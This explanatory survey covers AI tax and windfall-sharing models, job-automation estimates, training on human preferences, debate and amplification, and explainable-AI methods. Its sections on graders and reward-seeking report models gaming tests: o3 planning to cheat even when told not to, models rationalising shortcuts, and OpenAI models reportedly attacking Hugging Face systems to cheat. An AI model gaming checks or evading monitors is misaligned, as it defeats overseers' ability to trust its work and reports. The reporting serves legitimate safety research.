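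For this stage Korinek and Lockwood imagine an AI system that owns all the capital, while people live entirely on the tax it pays. They compare the capital to a tree that a society can harvest now or leave to grow. If K is the capital after the AI system has produced its output and met its own spending, a tax at rate τ gives people τK to consume and leaves (1 − τ)K to grow. A higher rate means more today and less in every later year. People value next year's consumption β times as much as this year's, and each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them. Adding up the benefits over all future years, the best rate is

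τ = 1 − β

Economists often put β at about 0.96, which gives a tax of 4%. Suppose that capital of 100 grows to 120 in a year. A 4% tax gives people 4.8, and the remaining 115.2 keeps growing. A 20% tax gives them 24 but leaves only 96, so the capital shrinks every year. By the tenth year, people get more per year under the 4% tax. The 4% tax is heavier than it sounds because it applies to the whole stock of capital, and in this example it takes about a quarter of the year's growth.

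The rate depends only on people's patience because of the assumption about doublings. If people are less willing to wait for consumption, fast growth becomes a reason to take more now, and the same example gives a rate of about 11%. The model also assumes that the AI system pays the tax. A system that owned the whole economy might be able to refuse, and the calculation does not cover how a government could make it comply.

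These answers leave out Webb's concern about inventors. In Korinek and Lockwood's model productivity is fixed, and in the robot-tax model the cost of robots falls regardless of the tax rate. Both models include the effect of taxes on how much people work, but not on how fast technology improves. This omission may not matter once machines do the inventing, but it matters a good deal in the years before, when governments would be raising taxes on the people whose ideas the transition needs.

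### Pledging windfall profits

Korinek and Lockwood also discuss ways for the public to share the gains without a new tax. A government could buy shares in AI companies through a public investment fund, or companies could sign a windfall clause, a voluntary promise to share exceptional profits widely.

Pledging a share of future profits costs a company little on average while large profits are still unlikely. If a company has a one in a thousand chance of earning $2 trillion a year, pledging 20% of annual profits above $1 trillion costs it an average of $200 million a year. If it does earn $2 trillion, it owes $200 billion a year and has a strong incentive to avoid paying, so the pledge is only as reliable as the contract behind it. Public shareholding avoids this problem because the government already owns its share, but the government has to buy the shares before they become valuable.

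Both arrangements work as insurance. They pay little if AI falls short of expectations and a great deal if it replaces most labour, which is also when revenue from wage taxes would collapse.

### Scoring jobs

None of these models forecasts how many people machines will displace, or when. In 2015, Russell and colleagues asked when, and in what order, various jobs would become automated. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), the best-known attempt at an answer, had already concluded that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne wrote it at Oxford and thanked Nick Bostrom and Daniel Dewey, who were both involved in the 2015 programme.

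"The Future of Employment" (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne met with machine learning researchers and labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, choosing the ones they felt most sure about. They labelled an occupation automatable only if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They then took nine traits from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, to measure what they considered hard for machines: handling objects in awkward spaces, creativity, and social skills such as persuasion. A statistical program learned how the traits related to the 70 labels and gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. The 47% is the share of US employment in occupations with a probability of 0.7 or above.

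Frey and Osborne tested the program by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half. It scored 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that their judgements followed a consistent pattern in the nine traits, but the program could also have scored well if those judgements were consistently wrong. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* points out that Frey and Osborne labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, while the program gave servers a 94% chance of automation. They had intended the program to overrule labels that looked mistaken, but nobody could tell in 2013 whether the label or the program was wrong.

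Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn replied that people with the same job title do different work. Suppose, for example, that machines could do 90% of the tasks of 50 bookkeepers who mostly enter data, and 55% of the tasks of 50 others who also advise clients. The average would be 72.5%, so with a 70% cut-off, a method that scores whole occupations would count all 100 as at high risk, while one that scores each person would count 50. Arntz and colleagues used workers' own reports of their tasks and estimated that about 9% of US workers were at high risk.

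Webb measured how exposed occupations are to a technology by comparing the wording of patents with descriptions of work tasks. Patents on diagnosing disease, for example, would raise a doctor's score. He first tried the method on software and industrial robots and found that occupations with high scores later lost jobs and pay. For AI, more skilled occupations scored higher. The method avoids relying on experts' guesses, but patents record what inventors tried to do, which may not work or find buyers.

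Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, scored language models. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. They asked whether a model could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering the quality, and people and OpenAI's GPT-4 model sorted more than 19,000 tasks into three groups:

- no exposure, where the model saves less time than that or makes the result worse;
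- direct exposure, where a chat assistant alone is enough;
- exposure with added software, where somebody would first have to build a tool around the model.

They then calculated three scores for each occupation. The lowest counts only directly exposed tasks, the highest also counts tasks that need further software, and the middle one gives those additional tasks half weight. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, two directly exposed and four needing software, scores 20%, 60% and 40% respectively. Based on human ratings, 3% of US workers have at least half of their tasks exposed by the lowest score and 49% by the highest. Eloundou and colleagues emphasised the middle score, which gives 19%.

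The raters seem to have agreed less than the figures suggest. People and GPT-4 gave the same answer on direct exposure for 81% of tasks, but each marked only about 15% of tasks as exposed, and two raters who did that at random would agree about 75% of the time. They agreed well above chance on the highest score. Eloundou and colleagues also acknowledged that the human raters knew language models well but came from few occupations, so they often judged work they had never done.

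| Score | What it rates | What counts | US result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Whole occupations | Machines could do every task | 47% of employment at high risk |
| Arntz and colleagues | Individual workers' tasks | Machines could do most of a person's tasks | About 9% of jobs at high risk |
| Webb | Tasks, against patents | Inventors have patented something similar | A ranking, with no total |
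| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks | A language model could halve the time | 3%, 19% or 49% of workers with half their tasks exposed |

These estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Eloundou and colleagues measured exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up, without distinguishing between helping workers and replacing them. An accountant who finishes in half the time may lose her job, or take on twice as many clients. Frey and Osborne did estimate replacement, but only whether it was technically possible. They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and said they did not estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate.

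The scores also differ on which workers are at risk. Frey and Osborne found low-paid, less educated workers most vulnerable, while Eloundou and colleagues found more exposure in better-paid jobs, especially those involving programming and writing. Much of the difference comes from what machines could do when each group wrote. Frey and Osborne expected creative and social work to stay out of reach for decades, and their examples of safe occupations included mathematicians. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, review how far this assumption has become outdated. In one 2025 experiment they cite, several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people.

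### Old scores and later employment

*Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, compared the 2013 scores with changes in employment from 2013 to 2021. Employment of insurance underwriters, at the top of the risk list, grew by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, at the bottom, fell by 8.9%. Across all occupations, higher risk went with weaker growth, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth.

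OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* covers 21 countries over the decade after 2012. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and by 18% in low-risk jobs, and no country lost jobs overall. Countries that initially had more high-risk jobs had faster employment growth. The risk scores therefore had some value for predicting which jobs would grow slowly, but they did not predict a fall in total employment.

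Broady and colleagues followed US employment from 2019 to 2024 and added a newer score, which Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) had built from 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The score rates each occupation by how much of its work people brought to Copilot and how often Copilot did that work successfully. It uses records of what people ask AI to do instead of guesses about what AI could do, but it covers only one product and the people who chose to use it.

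Employment rose by 4% over the five years in the occupations with the highest Copilot scores and fell by about 1% in those with the lowest. Occupations that were high-risk on the 2013 scores shrank by 3% on average and moderate-risk ones by 6%, and both did worse than low-risk ones. Some individual predictions look very good, since the number of telemarketers fell by 51% and the number of switchboard operators by 47%.

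The averages are sensitive to outliers because they give every occupation equal weight, however few people work in it. The high-risk group includes fashion models, whose numbers rose by 131%. Without them, high-risk occupations shrank by about 6% on average, the same as moderate-risk ones. The 70 occupations compared also came from the two extremes of the Copilot ranking, so they do not represent the whole labour market.

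The pandemic also complicates the comparison. In 2020 it reduced employment by 4% in occupations with high Copilot scores and by almost 10% in those with low ones, and much of the later change was recovery. The data end in 2024, before AI systems could do long tasks on their own. Occupations shrink or grow for many reasons besides AI, and isolating its effect requires comparing similar workers with and without it, using workplace trials and payroll records.

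## Experiments in training systems on human judgements

Learning from behaviour requires someone who can demonstrate what they want, and people often can't. For example, steering a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip is very hard, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for training systems on such comparisons. Three of Christiano's co-authors worked at DeepMind.

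They described the method as a special case of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative game, in which the human can only state preferences. Asking people instead of watching them does not remove the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because a stated choice is also behaviour and people sometimes choose badly. But it requires a weaker assumption, since designers no longer have to model how people plan and need only assume that people usually recognise a good result when they see one.

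### Comparing two clips

The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

- An agent acts in a game or a simulated body and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The reward comes from a reward model, a second trained model that predicts what people would prefer.
- A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. She says which is better, that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them.
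- A computer adjusts the reward model so that its scores fit all the comparisons so far.

The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If the totals for two clips are r₁ and r₂, the probability that the person prefers the first is

P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

This is the noisy-choice formula with α set to 1. For totals of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first clip is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. If she chooses it, the reward model receives a small penalty of −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If she chooses the second, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and the computer moves the two scores closer together. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps any predicted probability at 0.95.

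Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons produced agents nearly as good as those trained on the true score. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results varied. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the true score because the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the agent never got beyond the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to follow.

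Training the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 human comparisons cost about $36, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so it repeated the same volley over and over. The reward model had learned only part of good play, and the agent pursued that part. The researchers concluded that people have to keep judging the agent's behaviour as it changes.

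The results with human feedback come from single runs, and the researchers gave the feedback for the backflip and for two of the eight robot tasks. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a small amount of feedback can be enough to train a system, but weaker evidence of how reliably this works when people outside the project give the feedback.

### From summaries to instructions

The same method works on text if people compare two pieces of writing instead of two clips. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI language models to summarise Reddit posts. In an earlier, similar project, the labellers had liked summaries that the researchers thought poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking how often labellers and researchers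 agreed. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

The labellers, whom the team hired through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, made 64,832 comparisons over thousands of hours. The language model first learned to imitate summaries that the posts' own authors had written, and then trained on the reward model. To stop it from drifting into strange text that the reward model had never seen, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score r:

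R = r − β ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives a summary, and p_old is the probability that the imitating model gave it. If β is 0.1 and the new model makes a summary 100 times as likely as before, its reward falls by 0.46.

A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human judgements, wrote summaries that labellers preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered their scores by about five percentage points. The reward model was also biased towards length. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

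*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to almost any request. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers and ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. The reward model trained on about 33,000 prompts. Ranking saves time because one ranking of four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons, and one ranking of nine gives 36.

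Labellers preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the GPT-3 model it started from 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The reinforcement learning used less than 2% of the computing needed for GPT-3's original training, so developers could make a model much more useful with little additional computing.

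InstructGPT also had clear weaknesses. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin, it answered that nobody can predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused the second mistake by telling labellers to reward humility, which led the reward model to reward hedging. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for it.

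The 85% preference for InstructGPT reflects the choices of a small group of contractors, who mostly spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. They followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and judged answers to other people's requests. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and OpenAI paid for only one judgement on most comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that they had aligned the model to these people's stated preferences and not to "human values". Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often, but they came from the same hiring services, so this is weak evidence about anyone else's preferences.

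### Pushing a reward model too hard

Stiennon and colleagues also trained several summarisers against an early reward model, varying how strongly each was optimised to score well. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, labellers liked them less, and eventually the reward model gave its highest scores to summaries that people disliked. This was a real example of Goodhart's law, which the 2015 agenda had applied to hypothetical systems.

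Measuring this carefully would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models to score highly on the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

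The simplest way to optimise is "best of n", in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the answers from the language model's usual ones by a distance d, where

d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

They found that the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast quality rises at first and β how soon it turns down. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here for illustration, the formula gives these values:

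| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The small reward model's own score rises throughout the table, so a developer who looked only at that score would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with ln d replacing the second d in the formula.

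Part of the shortfall arises because the highest scores go partly to answers with random errors in their favour. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error, and both vary equally. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better. If all the errors were of this kind, true quality would keep rising, but more slowly. It fell in the experiment, so the reward model must also have made worse errors on the unusual answers that heavy optimisation finds.

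Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the fall, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty like the one in Stiennon and colleagues' formula worked much like stopping training early. It gave no better quality for the same distance, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings. The gold model's judgements are also easier to copy than people's, because it always ranks the same pair the same way, while InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time.

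Some newer methods have no separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also overoptimize, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them too, with GPT-4 as the judge. Less capable models relied more on simple features such as length, the bias that Stiennon and colleagues had found. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how far a developer can optimize with a given amount of preference data, a question earlier work had left open.

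### Written principles and AI judges

Human comparisons also take time to collect, and they don't show why people preferred one answer to another. *Constitutional AI*, a method from Anthropic, replaces some of these comparisons with a short list of written principles. A model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of the principles and rewrites it, and then trains on the rewritten answers. Next, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. A reward model learns from these choices, and reinforcement learning continues as before. In the experiments, people still compared answers for helpfulness but did not label them for harm.

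*Constitutional AI* (2022) gives four reasons for training an assistant with AI judges that follow a written list of principles. AI judges can supervise more output than people can, and the assistant can explain its objection to a harmful request instead of dodging it. Anyone can read the principles, and a developer who wants to change the assistant's behaviour can edit them instead of collecting new human comparisons.

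Anthropic has since published constitutions for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. Outsiders can read and dispute these texts, unlike the private judgements of 40 contractors. This is a step towards the openly agreed standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted, although the company still decides what the text contains. The judging model also has to interpret the principles, and if it shares a blind spot with the model it judges, neither will detect the resulting mistakes.

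### Tasks that people cannot check alone

Gao and colleagues used a gold model's scores to define which answer was better. When people judge answers instead, they often don't know which is better, which is why Christiano had suggested in 2015 that a weaker AI system help them judge a stronger one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question with the help of a model that handles easier parts of it. The model is then trained to imitate the answers they produce together, and the person uses the improved model on harder questions.

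Suppose a model can add up one page of a company's accounts. A person asks it for the totals of ten separate pages and adds them to get the total for all ten. The model then learns to produce ten-page totals in one step, so the person can add ten of those to get the total for 100 pages. After another round, the person can get the total for 1,000 pages, without ever adding more than ten numbers at a time.

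Errors build up in the same way. If the model misreads 1% of pages and nobody catches the errors, a total taken from 100 pages is wrong about 63% of the time. Christiano feared this kind of gradual loss in 2015. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of the method in which, as a safeguard, the person and the current model together inspect each new model as it trains.

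Some tasks are also harder to divide. Checking whether any two pages of a 1,000-page contract contradict each other means comparing 499,500 pairs of pages. Christiano and colleagues reported that their method learned complex behaviours efficiently, but they tested it in algorithmic environments, which did not show how well people can break up everyday problems. The Factored Cognition project, which the Future of Life Institute funded in 2018, studied that question.

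Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a different kind of help in *AI safety via debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who has won. In the contract example, one system says the contract is consistent. The other only has to name two clauses that conflict, and the judge reads those two. With the accounts, one system gives a grand total and the other disputes it. The first must then give ten subtotals, and the second picks the one it thinks is wrong. After three rounds, they are arguing about a single page. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the general idea as the debate closing in on a claim that is easy to check.

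The proposal depends on lies being easier to expose than to defend. This may not hold if a dishonest debater builds an argument so long and complicated that the honest one knows it is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues have designed a new form of debate to avoid it. Debate can also fail if the judge favours the better speaker over the honest one.

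In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate only in a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits, and wrote that finding out whether it works with human judges would take significant research. That research continues. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) comes from a project with the Australian government's AI Safety Institute. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) separates the content of a debater's argument from its style. A language model writes each turn from two plans. One fixes the evidence, the claim under attack and the conclusion, and the other changes only the style in which the argument connects them. If a judge reaches different verdicts on two versions of the same debate, the style must be the cause.

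### Automatic graders and cheating

Publications from OpenAI and Apollo Research in 2026 partly describe how leading models are now trained. Developers still use example answers and preference data, but they also use a lot of reinforcement learning in which a program called a grader scores the result. Many of the training tasks have answers a computer can verify, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. Other rewards encourage a particular style. Human comparisons are therefore one source of reward among several.

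OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a style reward went wrong. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward for playful language. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward also tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained two thirds of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as other responses.

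The habit then spread to answers for users who had not chosen that personality. OpenAI had reused some of the model's own outputs as training examples, so each round of training could strengthen the habit. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but its next model, GPT-5.5, had already begun training. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count. A reward that slightly favoured something less visible, such as agreeing with the user, would be harder to trace, and released assistants have shown that problem too.

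Graders also create opportunities for reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports tests of OpenAI's o3 on programming and research tasks. METR caught o3 gaming the scoring in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks. On another set, where the model could see how the scoring worked, cheating was more than 43 times as common.

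METR then tried different instructions on one task, with 20 runs for each. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs both with the original wording and when the prompt asked it not to cheat. The figure was 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. After one such plan, METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Unlike the earlier boat-racing programs that went in circles to collect points, o3 could tell that its behavior went against what people wanted.

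More recent tests have found the same behaviour in many models, at different rates. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 leading models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. When the models took a shortcut, they gave a rationale for it 72% of the time, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI by Rogero (2026). Rogero also collected evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. One study found that they do, except for OpenAI's models, another found that they do, except for Anthropic's, and a third found that more capable models cheat less.

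Training does not always produce cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to cheat on these problems through reinforcement learning. They suspected that cheating learned on one problem tends not to transfer to others in the Qwen 3 models they used. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports the opposite in text versions of small puzzles that test for classic safety failures. The models scored well on the visible reward and badly on a hidden measure of safety. Reinforcement learning widened the gap because the models settled on a strategy that earned high reward before they had tried safer ones.

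Making tests harder to exploit reduces cheating, but capable models try other ways to cheat. Rogero reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Punishing the cheating that a monitor catches is also risky, because it rewards cheating that the monitor misses. METR therefore preferred to fix the scoring each time a model exploited it.

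### Pleasing people or pleasing the grader

A model that tries to do what people want and a model that tries to do whatever the grader will reward can both pass every test described so far. They behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people want, so a developer cannot tell from a high win rate with human judges which one she has.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish seeking a grader's reward from following a developer's values. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who value honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they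 could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

Højmark and colleagues used saved versions of o3 from a capabilities training run with no safety training. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, so the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned would earn reward.

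The researchers trained the beliefs into the model because a capable model might recognise an instruction in the prompt as a test. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please one group each: graders, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, it identified the right group every time. Still, the experiments cover mostly coding, and the invented documents may have influenced the models in unintended ways. The run also lacked the safety training that a released model receives, so the 87% figure does not describe the released o3.

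Højmark and colleagues explain why safety training may not fix a model that tries to please its grader. Suppose a developer catches such a model breaking promises and trains it until it stops. The model may have come to care about keeping promises, or it may only have learned that this grader penalises breaking them. Either way it gives the same answers during training, so it earns the same reward.

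## Experiments that give people explanations of machine decisions

Explainable AI tries to give people reasons for individual machine decisions. A doctor needs to know why an AI made a diagnosis, and a loan applicant needs to know why a bank's model refused them. Researchers soon had programs that produced reasons, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether those reasons help people make better decisions.

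### Robots that describe their routes

Manuela Veloso's CoBots carry objects in baskets and escort visitors around buildings at Carnegie Mellon University. They have no hands, so they ask passers-by to press the lift buttons. By January 2017 they had travelled more than 1,200 km (Veloso, 2017, *Transparency in Robot Autonomy*). They spent much of that time out of sight, and their logs held numbers that only a developer would want to read. Kumar reports that the team began to wonder what happened on the trips.

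Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, described a program that turns the record of a route into sentences. Different listeners want different accounts, so the program has three settings, which together form the "verbalization space":

- Abstraction sets the vocabulary. Its four levels run from map coordinates, through distances and angles, then left and right turns, to named corridors and rooms.
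- Locality sets which part of the trip to describe: all of it, one region such as a floor, or the surroundings of one landmark.
- Specificity sets the amount of detail: a general picture, a summary for each floor, or an account of every stretch.

These settings allow 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 ways to describe any trip. The program labels the route with landmarks from an annotated map, keeps the part the listener asked about, divides that part into stretches and fills in a sentence template for each stretch.

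In one example, a robot travels from office 3201 on the third floor to office 7416 on the seventh. For a researcher who wants full detail, it describes the trip in seven clauses, covering the first corridor, the lift, a bridge, a kitchen, the second corridor and the offices at either end. For a visitor who walks with it and asks only about the last floor, it says, "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

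Rosenthal and colleagues tested the program on 24 routes by counting the words it produced. Detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, and general pictures averaged 10 to 18. The settings changed the text as intended, but the test did not measure whether anyone understood the robot better.

In a paper that Veloso attached to her slides, Vittorio Perera and colleagues let people choose the kind of account they got by asking for it. They had 100 online workers imagine that the robot had just arrived at their office and write 24 requests each. A program trained on these requests sorted them into six types with 73% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. Real requests may be harder to sort, because the survey's questions contained hints about the wording. For example, one question was how the worker would get the robot to "thoroughly recount its path".

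*Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language* (Selvaraj, 2017) distinguishes describing a robot's route from giving a reason for it. "I came by Fifth Avenue" is a description, and adding "because it was the shortest way" makes it an explanation. The verbalization method relied on people labelling the map by hand, which is impractical for large buildings. Selvaraj therefore trained a neural network to recognise from a camera image which floor the robot had reached, and it made no mistakes on the test images. To explain the network's decisions, he had a program mark the parts of the image that influenced it most and name the objects there.

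Language models have since made the narration much easier. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) presents a system that uses a language model to narrate a robot's sensor data. It reports that the narration helped people and robots recover from failures more efficiently, which is better evidence of usefulness than a word count.

### How LIME and SHAP explain a refused loan

It is easy to see why a program that plans routes by distance chose a particular route, but a trained model's decisions depend on many numerical settings. Researchers call such a system a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps between. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining a single decision of any black box by experimenting on the system.

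Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant an 80% probability of refusal. She missed a payment last year and has large debts. LIME works in four steps:

1. Vary the input. A program makes copies of her application and replaces one or more details with ordinary values.
2. Record the model's answer for each copy.
3. Weight the copies by their closeness to the real application. The weight is e^(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real application and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. In this example, each changed detail halves the weight.
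4. Fit a simple model, usually a short weighted sum, to the answers. Errors on heavily weighted copies count most.

| Copy of the application | Model's probability of refusal | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and large debts (the real one) | 0.80 | 1 |
| Missed payment only | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Large debts only | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The weighted sum that fits these four answers best is

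refusal ≈ −0.08 + 0.47 × (missed payment) + 0.37 × (large debts)

where each bracket is 1 if the applicant has the problem and 0 if not. The explanation tells her that both problems counted against her, and the missed payment somewhat more.

The formula is only an approximation. It gives 0.76 for her real application, and a probability below zero for somebody with neither problem. It also doesn't show that each problem matters much more when the other is present. Ribeiro and colleagues aimed only for a formula that holds close to the case in question, and acknowledged that even there a model may behave too irregularly for any short formula to fit. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes such a pattern in image recognition, where explanations are often noisy for ordinary models but frequently readable for models trained to withstand small changes.

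Real applications have many more details, so LIME tries a random sample of the possible copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that this sampling adds uncertainty to the explanation, which users should take into account.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which also produces a weighted sum but takes the weights from game theory. It adds the details one at a time and averages the change each one makes to the prediction over every possible order. If the missed payment is added first, the probability of refusal rises from 0.10 to 0.30. If it is added after the debts, the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.80. The missed payment's weight is the average of these two increases, 0.20 and 0.60, which is 0.40. The same calculation gives the debts a weight of 0.30. The two weights and the starting value of 0.10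 add up to 0.80, the model's prediction.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations of this form, only these weights meet three conditions. The parts must add up to the model's output, a missing detail must get no credit, and a detail must not lose credit when the model changes in a way that makes that detail matter more. LIME's usual weights break at least one of these conditions, as the 0.76 above shows.

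Exact SHAP values take a lot of computation, since 20 features have more than a million subsets. The usual shortcuts treat the features as independent, so they may score combinations of values that do not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

The applicant may care more about what to change than about how much each factor contributed to the refusal. If the bank refuses anyone above 50%, either clearing the debts or having no missed payment would have been enough to avoid refusal. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, lists counterfactuals among the popular types of explanation, though studies most often use methods such as LIME and SHAP.

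### Testing explanations on people

Ribeiro and colleagues ran some of the early experiments on whether explanations of machine decisions help people. They began with two programs that sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christian and atheist ones. The explanations showed that the first program relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with religion. It scored 94% on messages held back for testing but only 57% on websites about the same subjects. The second program, trained without many of these misleading words, scored 89% and 69%. Anyone going by the test scores would therefore have picked the first program, which did worse on the websites.

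For each way of choosing and explaining the examples, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 100 online workers with no training in machine learning to compare the two programs. The workers were good at identifying the better one. In another test, workers marked words that the program should ignore. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in all, the program did much better on the websites.

For their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The model learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before the students saw explanations of the predictions, 10 of the 27 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

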